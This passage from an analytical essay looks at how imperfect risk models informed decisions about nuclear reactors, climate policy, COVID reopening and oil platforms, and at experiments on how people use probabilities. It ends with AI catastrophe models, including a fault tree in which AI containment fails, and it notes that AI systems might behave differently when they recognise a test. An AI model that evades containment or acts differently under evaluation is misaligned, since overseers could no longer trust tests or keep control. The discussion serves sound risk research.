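The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1972 with a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. Before the team finished, Congress abolished the agency and gave its regulatory duties to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the study in 1975. The study cost about $4 million.

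The team had no meltdowns to count, so it calculated the probability of one from smaller failures that do happen. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens next as each safety system works or doesn't. A fault tree traces the failure of one of those systems back to its possible causes. The team calculated the probability of each path to a meltdown by combining data on how often pumps, pipes and valves fail and how often operators and maintenance workers make mistakes.

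The total was about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, and the team put the uncertainty at a factor of five in either direction. In the executive summary, the team estimated that 100 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people, not counting later cancer deaths. It pointed out that a meteor was equally likely to kill that many people in the United States.

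Reactors had not run long enough to confirm or refute these numbers. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for a total of about 300 years without a meltdown. At the 95% confidence level, that record rules out only rates above about one in 100 per year, which is 200 times the team's estimate.

After a congressional committee chairman complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. They could not tell whether the study's meltdown probability was too high or too low. They were certain that its stated uncertainty was too small, but couldn't say by how much (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

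One reason was that the team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If a fire also has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the cables to both, the probability of losing both pumps is about 11 times as high. Assuming that the pumps fail independently is the same kind of error as treating the four steps of a cyberattack as independent.

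A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. But the operators made emergency repairs and shut the reactors down, and the study gave no credit for such improvisation. The incident therefore illustrated one error that made the study too optimistic and another that made it too pessimistic. The electricity industry's research institute argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's numbers were most likely too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, they were off by a factor of less than four.

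Lewis and his colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said the agency should use it to direct its research and regulation toward reactors' weakest points.

The commission accepted both the criticism and the advice. On January 18, 1979, its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable. In the same statement, the commission supported wider use of the method. It also gave its staff instructions for each way of using the study.

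| Use of the study | Instruction to staff |
|---|---|
| Comparing reactor accidents with other dangers | Show how wide the uncertainty is |
| Comparing accident sequences, designs or safety requirements | Allowed, if the data are good enough for a fair comparison and staff consider the Lewis group's criticisms |
| Estimating the actual failure probability of a subsystem | Only with adequate data, and with either a measure of the uncertainty or a cautious analysis |
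| Making a regulatory decision | Don't use the study's probabilities as the principal basis |
| Licensing a particular site with the study's model of accident consequences | Not until someone has refined and tested the model |

These rules for using indicative values applied the standard of adequacy for purpose decades before AI risk modelers took up the problem. But the distinction was hard to communicate. *The New York Times* reported that the NRC had revoked its support for the study, while the NRC told a correspondent that it had not. A senior NRC official later recalled that the decision had a chilling effect on the staff.

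### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A cooling pump failed, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and water escaped from the reactor. The instruments suggested that the valve had closed, and the operators made several mistakes that uncovered the fuel.

Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400*, an NRC history of the study, why this kind of accident had received too little attention. Before the study, most safety work concerned large pipe breaks, in which the pressure drops quickly and low-pressure pumps can flood the reactor with water. After a small leak the pressure stays high, so the operators need high-pressure pumps. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than engineers had thought, and that large breaks contributed less.

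The team also found that human error and transients (events that force a reactor to shut down) were important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect these findings.

The study did not predict the actual sequence of events, though. It analyzed a reactor of a different design and included no case in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. Small leaks, human error and forced shutdowns are also such broad categories that many accidents would have matched at least one. The better evidence for the study is that it ranked small leaks above large breaks, contrary to the engineers' priorities, and the next serious accident involved a small leak.

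The accident is much weaker evidence about the study's headline meltdown rate. By then the large reactors had run for roughly 350 years in total. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was just under 2%. If the true rate was five times higher, at the top of the team's range, the chance was about 8%. The accident suggests that the estimate was too low, but we can't tell by how much from one event. In 2015, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, judged the study's accident frequencies "more or less right".

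The study was more clearly useful in identifying a faulty valve arrangement. The team found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to meltdown risk in one of the two reactors it examined. By 1978 the problem had been addressed wherever it applied. The repair was cheap and dealt with the largest known weakness, so it was worthwhile whether or not the figure of one in 20,000 was right.

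### How the method entered regulation

Commissions that investigated Three Mile Island called for more risk assessment, and the NRC paid for new research on fires, earthquakes and human error. By 1982, the agency's chairman considered the method important for licensing reviews, safety requirements, new designs and inspection priorities. In 1988 the NRC issued a rule on station blackouts, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power. The 1975 study had identified blackouts as an important danger.

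The NRC also handled its next major assessment differently, publishing a draft in 1987 and substantially changing both the analysis and the report after outside experts criticized it. The final version came out in 1990 and had 15 more years of data than the previous assessment. The commission formally endorsed wider use of the method in 1995 and issued a guide to using it in 1998.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) historian Thomas Wellock argues in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that probabilistic risk assessment did better once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and engineers could use it to make them safer. This fits the distinction between using a model to certify that something is safe and using it to compare options.

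Even when a model is used only to compare risks, leaving out an accident sequence can distort the priorities. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, Japan. A plant owner who ranked only pump and valve failures would have had no reason to build a higher seawall.

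The reactor case is good evidence that a risk model can find weak points even when its estimate of total risk is unreliable, but this one case doesn't show that regulators will usually use what such a model finds. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that the method's eventual success has given accounts of it a "narrative of inevitability". NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s and then backed away from them because the results were so uncertain. The NRC might have done the same if the 1979 accident had been a large pipe break.

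### Climate damage and local climate

Climate-economy models connect emissions to warming and warming to economic losses. In 2010 a US government working group ran three of them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Its central estimate was $21, using a discount rate of 3% a year for future losses. A 5% rate lowered the estimate to $5, and a 2.5% rate raised it to $35.

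The MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that economic models of climate change were "close to useless" for policy analysis. He wrote that the choice of discount rate is arbitrary and that the equations for damage have no basis in theory or data. He also argued that we can learn nothing from the models about the possibility of a climate catastrophe, which he considered the most important reason to worry about emissions. In his view, the models' numbers create an illusion of knowledge.

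Defenders of the models, including the economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, replied that agencies have to use some value for carbon damage. Leaving carbon out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to valuing the damage at zero, and a federal appeals court had ruled in 2007 that the value was certainly not zero. A published model also lets critics see which assumption produced the number. Pindyck didn't want to use zero either. He supported a carbon tax as insurance against catastrophe, and suggested asking experts directly about extreme outcomes.

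The government kept using the models and revised them. By 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate was $190 a ton, several times the 2010 figure even after adjusting for inflation. A change that large supports Pindyck's view that the original number was unreliable, but whether the error mattered depends on the regulation. A rule that cuts emissions for $3 a ton passes the test at $5, $21 or $190, so the dispute doesn't affect it. A rule that costs $100 a ton fails with every 2010 estimate quoted above and passes with the 2023 one. Nobody can observe the social cost of carbon directly, so this history can't show which estimate was right.

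Planners who design drains and flood barriers need forecasts for particular places. The UK's 2009 climate projections, called UKCP09, gave them probabilities of different changes in climate on a 25-kilometer grid. For example, the projections gave a 50% chance that average summer rainfall in central London would be 20–30% lower by 2080 if emissions followed a middle path. The government intended the projections to inform decisions about transport, health care, water supply and coastal defenses.

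Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013), in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, examined how the project produced these probabilities. Its global climate model used a grid of about 300 kilometers and was slow to run, so the project team replaced the ocean with a simpler version. They ran this simplified model 280 times while varying 31 uncertain settings, then estimated statistically what other settings would have produced. They gave more weight to settings whose results matched past observations, and used a regional model to refine the grid from 300 kilometers to 25.

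Varying the settings can't reveal structural error, so the team added an allowance for it. They measured how far their model differed from 12 other climate models and used that difference to estimate how far their model was from the real climate. This works only if the other models' errors are independent, and the team acknowledged in the project's documentation that some errors were common to all of them. For example, the models of the time made mountain ranges too smooth and too low. They also failed to reproduce the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, even when researchers gave them the sea temperatures from that decade.

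The documentation described the allowance as a likely lower bound on the uncertainty. Frigg and his coauthors worried more that the whole distribution was in the wrong place. A water company that doubled the width of the range as a precaution would still plan around the same central value, and a more realistic model might give a very different one.

They objected to planners treating the probabilities as reliable odds, but did not claim to have proved the projections wrong. Nobody can check a forecast for 2080 yet. They thought that knowing even roughly what is likely to happen might be reason enough to cut emissions.

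Despite the criticism, the UK's next projections, in 2018, again included probabilities on a 25-kilometer grid. A planner who accepts the criticism can still use such projections for robust decision making, by checking whether a reservoir would suffice with 30% less summer rain and in some worse cases that are unlikely according to the projections.

### Seventeen models of one epidemic

In the spring of 2020, American officials had to decide when workplaces could reopen, and epidemic models gave them conflicting forecasts. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 research teams with 17 models to evaluate the same four options for a hypothetical US county of 100,000 people that had recorded 180 COVID-19 cases and six deaths by May 15. All four options kept schools closed throughout the six-month projection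 and differed only in when nonessential workplaces reopened.

The teams submitted results, discussed them anonymously with a facilitator, and then revised them. The discussion exposed several misunderstandings. The teams had given different numbers of days closed for the option that kept workplaces closed throughout, because they had started counting on different dates. Another option was redundant because it reopened workplaces when daily cases fell to 1% of their peak, which never happened in several models. The organizers changed the threshold to 5%. The MTAIR team had put off collecting numbers from experts for fear of similar misunderstandings.

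The table shows the combined results of the second round, with equal weight for each team.

| When workplaces reopen | Reduction in median infections, compared with reopening at once | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Not within the six months | 82% | 184 |
| When daily cases fall below 5% of their peak | 66% | 129 |
| Two weeks after the peak | 46% | 96 |
| At once | – | 0 |

The models gave very different estimates of the number of infections if workplaces reopened at once, but that option ranked worst in all of them. The rankings were also generally consistent for deaths and hospital admissions, but less so for the probability of a second outbreak. Most individual models understated the uncertainty, typically capturing less than half of the uncertainty in the combined results.

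The models' agreement on rankings doesn't settle how long workplaces should stay closed, because the better an option ranked on health, the more days it kept them closed. According to the combined medians, keeping workplaces shut for the full six months instead of reopening two weeks after the peak would have meant 88 more days of closure and roughly 17,000 fewer infections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the benefit, which the models disagreed about.

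### Could shared assumptions explain the agreement?

Shea and colleagues did not expect the models' rankings to be so consistent, given how little anyone knew at the time about the effects of closing workplaces. They checked whether differences in the models' structure or assumptions predicted the rankings and found no obvious link. They also found no obvious uncertainty that would change which option was best. But comparing models can only reveal the effects of assumptions that differ between them, so the comparison would have missed the effect of any assumption that all 17 models shared.

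The options themselves provide a likely candidate, because they run from the strictest to the loosest. If a model assumes that people infect one another at work and that closing workplaces doesn't increase infections elsewhere, stricter options will nearly always look better for health. A very simple epidemic model shows how this can happen. If each infected person initially infects R others, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies

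z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Suppose that closing workplaces reduces R by 20%. If R starts at 1.5, closure reduces the share infected from 58% to 31%. If R starts at 2.5, closure reduces it only from 89% to 80%. The benefit is almost three times as large in the first case, but closure results in fewer infections than staying open in both cases, and would for any other starting R above 1. This ranking follows entirely from the assumption that closure reduces transmission.

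The common instructions shifted the models' results in the same direction. Every team assumed that schools stayed closed, that travel restrictions continued and that nobody traced contacts. The teams counted infections only until November 15, so an option that postponed infections past that date would have looked as good as one that prevented them.

The agreement that closure beats reopening on health is therefore weak evidence, because the question made that answer almost certain. Two other results were more informative because they don't follow from the order of the options. The combined results showed that waiting for cases to fall to 5% of the peak would protect health noticeably less well than staying closed, although the organizers had hoped it would do almost as well. Even with workplaces closed for six months, the median probability of another outbreak was 71%.

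*Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* tested different ways of combining rankings in two other outbreak examples. Adding noisy models made little difference to the chosen intervention, but adding biased ones affected how robust the ranking was. Random errors tend to cancel across many models, but a bias that several share does not. Similarly, if ten AI risk models all rank more safety research above less, their agreement is weak evidence if they all assume that safety research reduces risk. Agreement on which of two equally expensive safety measures works better would be stronger evidence.

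Shea and colleagues also compared the projections with 84 real counties of similar size that kept stay-at-home orders until November. Those counties reported a median of 48 deaths, while the combined models had projected 73. The middle half of the counties reported between 27 and 71 deaths, and the corresponding projected range was 12 to 228. This is a reasonable result for models built so early in a new epidemic, but the comparison tests only the strictest option. Testing the ranking would require comparing these counties with ones that reopened, which probably differed in other ways as well.

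Participants received the final results on July 17, two months after the hypothetical county would have reopened. Federal health officials who took part said the project had given them timely evidence that closures would have to be combined with other measures. The exercise also helped prepare for a permanent group of modeling teams, which produced 13 rounds of projections in just over a year. By the time of the Omicron variant, the group could repeat a round in a little over two weeks. That faster process may have been more useful to officials than the original ranking.

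### Oil platforms off California

In the other three cases, people disputed a model's accuracy, but the Rigs-to-Reefs project used a model to help organizations that disagreed about what to do with old oil platforms off the California coast. The oil companies' leases required them to remove the platforms completely. But fish and other sea life had colonized the underwater structures, and removing only the top would preserve much of this habitat and cost less. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen, shipping interests and government agencies had argued for years.

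The project compared complete removal with partial removal on cost, fish production, air pollution and other effects. Participants could say how much each effect mattered to them and see which option ranked higher. According to the modelers, 20 of the 22 organizations came to support partial removal.

According to their published analysis, agreement was possible because uncertainty about costs and other outcomes affected the choice much less than disagreement about values, especially about how strictly to hold companies to their leases. The organizations could therefore stop arguing about most of the estimates, because no plausible figure would have changed the preferred option.

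The count of 20 out of 22 comes from people with an interest in the method's reputation, so it deserves less weight than public statements by the organizations would. California did pass a law in 2010 that allows partial removal, which anyone can verify. But the law gives the state a share of the money that companies save, so legislators had a good reason to vote for it without any model. At least one prominent environmental group, the Environmental Defense Center, opposed it. The model may well have helped people agree, but in the ten years after the law passed, no company used it to turn a platform into a reef.

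The disagreement about AI also differs in kind. Carlsmith and Soares disagree mainly about what will happen, so letting each enter their own values into a shared model wouldn't bring them much closer to agreement.

### What AI catastrophe lacks

Rasmussen's team could estimate the probability of an event that had never happened because it had records of how often the parts failed. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, and the next valve from the same factory will behave in much the same way. AI companies can also measure some components, such as how often a monitoring system misses a dangerous action. But an AI system might behave differently if it recognizes a test. Developers also replace their systems so often that a failure rate measured on one may not apply to the next. And nobody has failure records for Carlsmith's later steps, such as power-seeking growing until it disempowers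 humanity.

Reactors also have a physical bottleneck. A large amount of radioactive material can escape only if the fuel melts, so the team could concentrate on how it might melt. The team still handled fires and earthquakes badly, but everyone agreed that melting fuel was the event to analyze. Researchers don't agree on any single event that every route to AI catastrophe must pass through.

Smaller accidents gave nuclear regulators further information. Before Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times at reactors from the same manufacturer. An incident at another of its plants in 1977 had foreshadowed parts of the accident, and one of the company's senior engineers had warned that operators needed clearer instructions. The company and the regulators failed to act on this evidence. After only six months, epidemic modelers could compare their projections with outcomes in 84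 counties. AI incidents can provide similar evidence about fraud or hacking, but it is much less clear what they reveal about catastrophe, because the most dangerous failures may involve abilities that current systems don't have.

The other fields also had time to correct their mistakes. The assessment that replaced the Reactor Safety Study came fifteen years after it, and the meltdown in between exposed the public to very little radiation. Climate economists have revised the social cost of carbon several times while governments continued to use it. A regulator who sets a safety requirement for AI can also revise it after a minor failure, but not after an existential catastrophe.

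## Experiments on people who decide with imperfect numbers

The methods in the earlier sections help only if people respond sensibly to the numbers. An official has to act on a 6% risk when the break-even probability is 4%, and keep using a model that is sometimes wrong if it still improves decisions. Psychologists have tested parts of this, mostly with military decisions and weather forecasts.

### Percentages and words

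US intelligence agencies usually describe probabilities in words such as "likely". Defenders of this practice worry that percentages look more scientific than they are and could make leaders too willing to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern on 208 national security officials at the National War College, most of them military officers. The officials read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. A randomly chosen group read the probabilities in words and the rest read percentages. All of them then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. Another 199 officials, at Air University, read one version of the hostage rescue, and 1,458 people recruited online read all three proposals.

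Average support for acting was lower when people read percentages instead of words. Among the Air University officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Online, percentages lowered average support for acting by 0.45 points. At the War College, the overall drop was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. However, support there fell by 0.92 for the version of the rescue that both groups of officials read.

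Part of the drop may come from how the researchers converted words into percentages. In the rescue scenario that both groups read, they converted an "unlikely" risk of harming civilians to 35%. But a review that Friedman and colleagues cite found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. People also take "likely" and "very likely" to mean slightly more than the 65% and 80% the researchers used. All three differences make the rescue look worse in percentages. The experiment is therefore good evidence that percentages don't make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that they make officials cautious. Wanting more information also isn't always wise. In the safeguard example, a perfect study lost all its value because it meant waiting two years.

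People estimate probabilities less accurately when they give percentages than when they choose from a set of phrases. The War College officials and 1,561 other people estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues converted all the answers to the same seven levels and scored them by the squared gap between the probability and the truth. Officials who gave percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, or 6% worse when the researchers used the usual meanings of the phrases. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials who used phrases.

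The weakest estimators accounted for most of the difference. Among officials who scored better than the median, those who used percentages did not do significantly worse. Training may help the others. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Anyone who collects experts' probabilities for an AI risk model could easily train them first, though training on questions with known answers may not make them more accurate about catastrophes.

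### Salting roads with inaccurate forecasts

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied how people use forecasts that often turn out to be wrong. They used a road-salting game, which LeClerc (2014) describes in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. On each of 120 simulated winter days, students decided whether to pay $1,000 to salt a town's roads. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty, so salting was worth its cost on average when the probability of freezing was above about 17%. Students could win a few real dollars by managing their budget well.

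All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as the number of "days like this" out of 100 on which it would freeze. Others saw advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule. The forecasts were wrong by 3.3°F on average in half of the game and by 6.5°F in the other half. The table shows how much more the students' decisions cost per day, in expectation, than the best policy. It covers the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

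| What students saw | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage chance | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |

All the students did worse with less accurate forecasts, but the decline was smaller for those who saw the chance of freezing. When a forecast just above freezing becomes less reliable, a freeze becomes more likely, so the right response is to salt more often. Students who saw the chance of freezing salted on 72% of the nights when salting was worthwhile, compared with 64% when forecasts were more accurate. For students who didn't see it, the share fell from 63% to 58%, apparently because they took the errors as a reason to ignore the warnings.

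Hardly any students worked out the break-even probability. Of the 155 who saw the chance of freezing, only two described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. The students who reported using a cutoff put it at about 31% on average if they saw percentages, and 27 days in 100 if they saw frequencies. An analyst who gives an official a risk estimate should therefore also give the break-even probability.

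Advice alone isn't enough. In a second experiment, with 164 students, explaining the 17% rule behind the advice didn't significantly improve decisions. In a third, with 170 students, those who saw both the advice and the percentage chance averaged an expected cost of $1,034 a day, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature.

### A rare and expensive event

Another of LeClerc's experiments is closer to the AI problem. Students faced a $12,000 penalty if the temperature fell to 0°F or below, unless they had bought a special treatment for $2,000. The ordinary $1,000 treatment did not prevent the penalty. Late in the first month, 286 students faced a night with a serious chance of such cold. Some saw only the forecast temperature, some also saw the percentage chance, and some also saw how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. The table shows how many bought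 the special treatment.

| Chance of extreme cold | Saw the percentage | Saw temperature only | Saw the relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 28% | 41% |
| 17% | 17% | 38% | 65% |
| 24% | 18% | 74% | 91% |
| 31% | 29% | 83% | 91% |

The roads were almost certain to freeze that night, so the students needed at least the ordinary treatment. The special treatment cost $1,000 more, and dividing that by $12,000 gives a break-even probability of about 8%. LeClerc instead divides $2,000 by $12,000, gets 17%, and concludes that the relative odds made some students overcautious at 10%. In fact, all the students should have bought the special treatment. Those who saw a percentage made the worst decisions at every level of risk.

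These students became less cautious when they saw percentages, while the officials in Friedman's experiment became, if anything, more cautious. One possible explanation is that a percentage reminds people that something may not happen, which makes them less willing to act. A 65% chance that the hostages are in the building makes a rescue look doubtful, and a 31% chance of extreme cold makes the special treatment look like a waste. If this explanation is right, an official who reads that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% may decide against a safeguard even though its break-even probability is 4%.

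Relative odds worked much better here, but an AI risk modeler can't easily use them. LeClerc calculated them from about 100 years of temperature records, and there is no such record of AI catastrophes. The experiment also had only about two dozen students in each cell of the table, and a mistake cost them at most a few dollars. People might consider a 10% chance of losing their lives more carefully.

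### Scenarios instead of forecasts

Robust decision making asks people to consider many possible futures instead of one forecast. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this changes what people choose. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several conflicting goals and a very uncertain future. One version of the tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios and the other as forecasts.

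*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a project description from the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions, cites earlier research suggesting that scenarios help people think of more options, and more adaptive ones. In the experiment, both groups explored the available options in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

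It is less clear whether they chose better, because focusing on the worst futures has the same drawbacks as the worst-case rule. An AI scenario could similarly lead officials to choose more robust policies without giving them a better idea of how likely the scenario is.

Other experiments offer little help. Phadnis (2017) searched the literature on scenario planning and found only three experiments on how it affects managers' judgment, all done with students. Two of them measured confidence and had opposite results. In the third, scenarios made people less sensitive to how the researchers worded a choice, and the participants rated their decisions more highly.

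### Why crude formulas can beat experts

An official who rejects a risk model usually falls back on expert judgment, which has a poor record in some fields. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed predictions by clinical psychologists and found that statistical formulas did better. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) showed that formulas often beat experts even when nobody has calculated the right weights.

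The formulas are linear models, which multiply each variable by a weight and add up the results. In one of Dawes's examples, judges predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten variables, such as test scores. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A formula that gave all ten variables equal weight reached 0.60. Even random weights reached 0.51, as long as each variable counted in the right direction.

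Crude weights work because good predictors tend to be correlated. Suppose two test scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the best formula gives the first test twice the weight of the second. A formula that weights them equally still produces scores that correlate at 0.98 with the best formula's scores. A student who does well on one test usually does well on the other, so the exact weights have little effect on the rankings. A formula also applies the same weights to every student, while a judge's weights vary from student to student.

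Someone still has to choose variables that predict the outcome and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought experts were good at this, but they learn it from many earlier cases. The formula's advantage is also an average over many predictions, so any single prediction may still be bad. There are no earlier AI catastrophes to learn from, and nobody will be able to average over many of them.

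Carlsmith's model also lacks the property that makes crude weights safe, because it multiplies its inputs, so halving any one of them halves the answer. Dawes's result is more useful for decisions that an AI company makes thousands of times. For example, a company could rank suspicious accounts by giving a few warning signs equal weight, without estimating a probability for any one account. It could then investigate the accounts at the top of the list and check how often the ranking was right.

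### Rejecting a model after it errs

People may refuse to use a model even when it forecasts better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They seem to have forgiven human errors more easily than the model's. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. That is a good reason to let users change a risk model's inputs, as the MTAIR team planned.

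In the road-salting game, students who started with the less accurate forecasts later trusted the more accurate ones less, and made worse decisions with them, than students who had seen the more accurate ones first. Knowing the chance of freezing no longer gave the first group a significant advantage.

Forecasters sometimes try to preserve trust by issuing fewer warnings. LeClerc tested this with 354 students in a version of the game with a 20% break-even probability. Raising the threshold for advising salt from 20% to 30% reduced false alarms but didn't significantly improve trust or decisions. Keeping the threshold at 20% and showing students the chance of freezing lowered their average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a day and made them more likely to follow the advice.

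### Anchoring on an arbitrary number

People also let irrelevant numbers influence their judgments, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Anchoring affects professionals too. In a German study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. They gave about eight months after a high roll and five after a low one.

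People reject a model after they see it fail, whereas anchoring can make them rely too much on its number before anyone knows the answer. No model of AI catastrophe has had its forecast tested, so anchoring is probably the greater danger. Calling a figure an indicative value may not help much, since Tversky and Kahneman's participants were anchored by a number even though they could see it came from a wheel.

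An official could write down an estimate before looking at the model's, but may then anchor on their own number. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them active negotiators, for the probabilities of different amounts of warming by 2100. The researchers then showed them projections from 30 climate models for a specific path of emissions and asked again.

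About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' probabilities almost exactly and 61% moved toward them, but on average their final answers stayed closer to their own first estimates than to the models'. MBA students who had prepared for a mock negotiation moved further toward the models' probabilities. Policymakers moved further when they could see each model's projection as a separate dot instead of only a range and an average.

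Bosetti and colleagues argue that policymakers should rationally have adopted the models' probabilities unless they were climate scientists or had private information about the models. That seems too strict, because the IPCC judged the models' range too narrow, which gave policymakers good reason to allow for more uncertainty than the models showed. But it doesn't justify moving back toward a first guess, which may have been less reliable than the models. The experiment measured only beliefs, so it can't show whether the policymakers' caution would have led to worse policies.

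### Experiments on AI risk

Few studies have looked at how people respond to information about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. After the event, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

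This suggests that newcomers are the easiest to persuade. But people who go to such an event aren't typical of the public, and without a comparison group it is hard to separate the effects of the arguments from those of being asked the same questions twice. The participants also became more confident, which would be an improvement only if their new estimates were better.

The survey experiment *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between possible forms of AI regulation. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity more strongly preferred regulation that put safety ahead of innovation. The researchers measured these perceptions but didn't try to change them, so the result doesn't show that a higher risk estimate would make someone support stricter rules.

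*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying a decision. It presents a tool that writes a report on an AI model's risks for particular uses and suggests ways to reduce them. The study compared these reports with standard documentation by asking 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two AI models for media work. With the reports, participants chose more cautiously and gave better arguments for their choices. However, better arguments don't guarantee better choices, and choosing an AI model for media work is very different from deciding whether to delay a dangerous AI system.

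No published experiment appears to test whether forecasts, scenarios or risk models of AI catastrophe help officials make better decisions. Researchers could adapt the road-salting game to test this by simulating an AI policy decision, setting the true probability of harm, and giving some officials a risk model with known errors. Comparing the officials' choices with the best possible ones would show whether the imperfect model helped, but not whether any real estimate of AI risk is accurate enough to use.

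## Structured models of AI catastrophe and what they can rank

None of these experiments gave people a model of AI catastrophe risk to use in a decision, although researchers have been building such models for a decade. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used fault trees, the method Rasmussen's team applied to reactors. They wanted to help governments, companies and funders choose between ways of improving the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

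### A fault tree without numbers

In their model, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold:

- AI systems can reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving themselves.
- People build a "seed" AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- People try to give it safe goals and fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
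- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum split some of these conditions into more specific ones and added five possible interventions: review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AI systems, and AI systems that restrain other AI systems. An arrow runs from each intervention to the conditions it might affect. Review boards have a separate arrow to each way of building a seed AI, because a board might easily notice a large dedicated project but miss an AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

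The model has no probabilities, so it shows where each intervention would act but not which is best. It does include a structural question that matters for spending, which is whether one successful safety measure in a seed AI would be enough or all of them would have to work. Developers could build in several such measures, including safe goals, stable goals, and openness to correction. Barrett and Baum didn't know the answer, so they labeled that point in the tree "AND/OR?".

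Suppose four measures each have an independent 50% chance of failing. A funder can cut the chance of failure to 10% for one measure, or to 40% for each of the four. The table shows the chance that the AI ends up unsafe.

| Funder's choice | If all four must fail (AND) | If one failure is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Fund nothing | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| Improve one measure a lot | 1.3% | 88.8% |
| Improve all four a little | 2.6% | 87.0% |

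The funder should concentrate the money if the gate is AND and spread it if the gate is OR. A more precise estimate of the 50% wouldn't settle which to do. Parts of the tree, such as the branch for copying a whole human brain into a computer, now look dated, but anyone who funds several safety methods at once still has to ask whether one success is enough.

### The 2023 Analytica model

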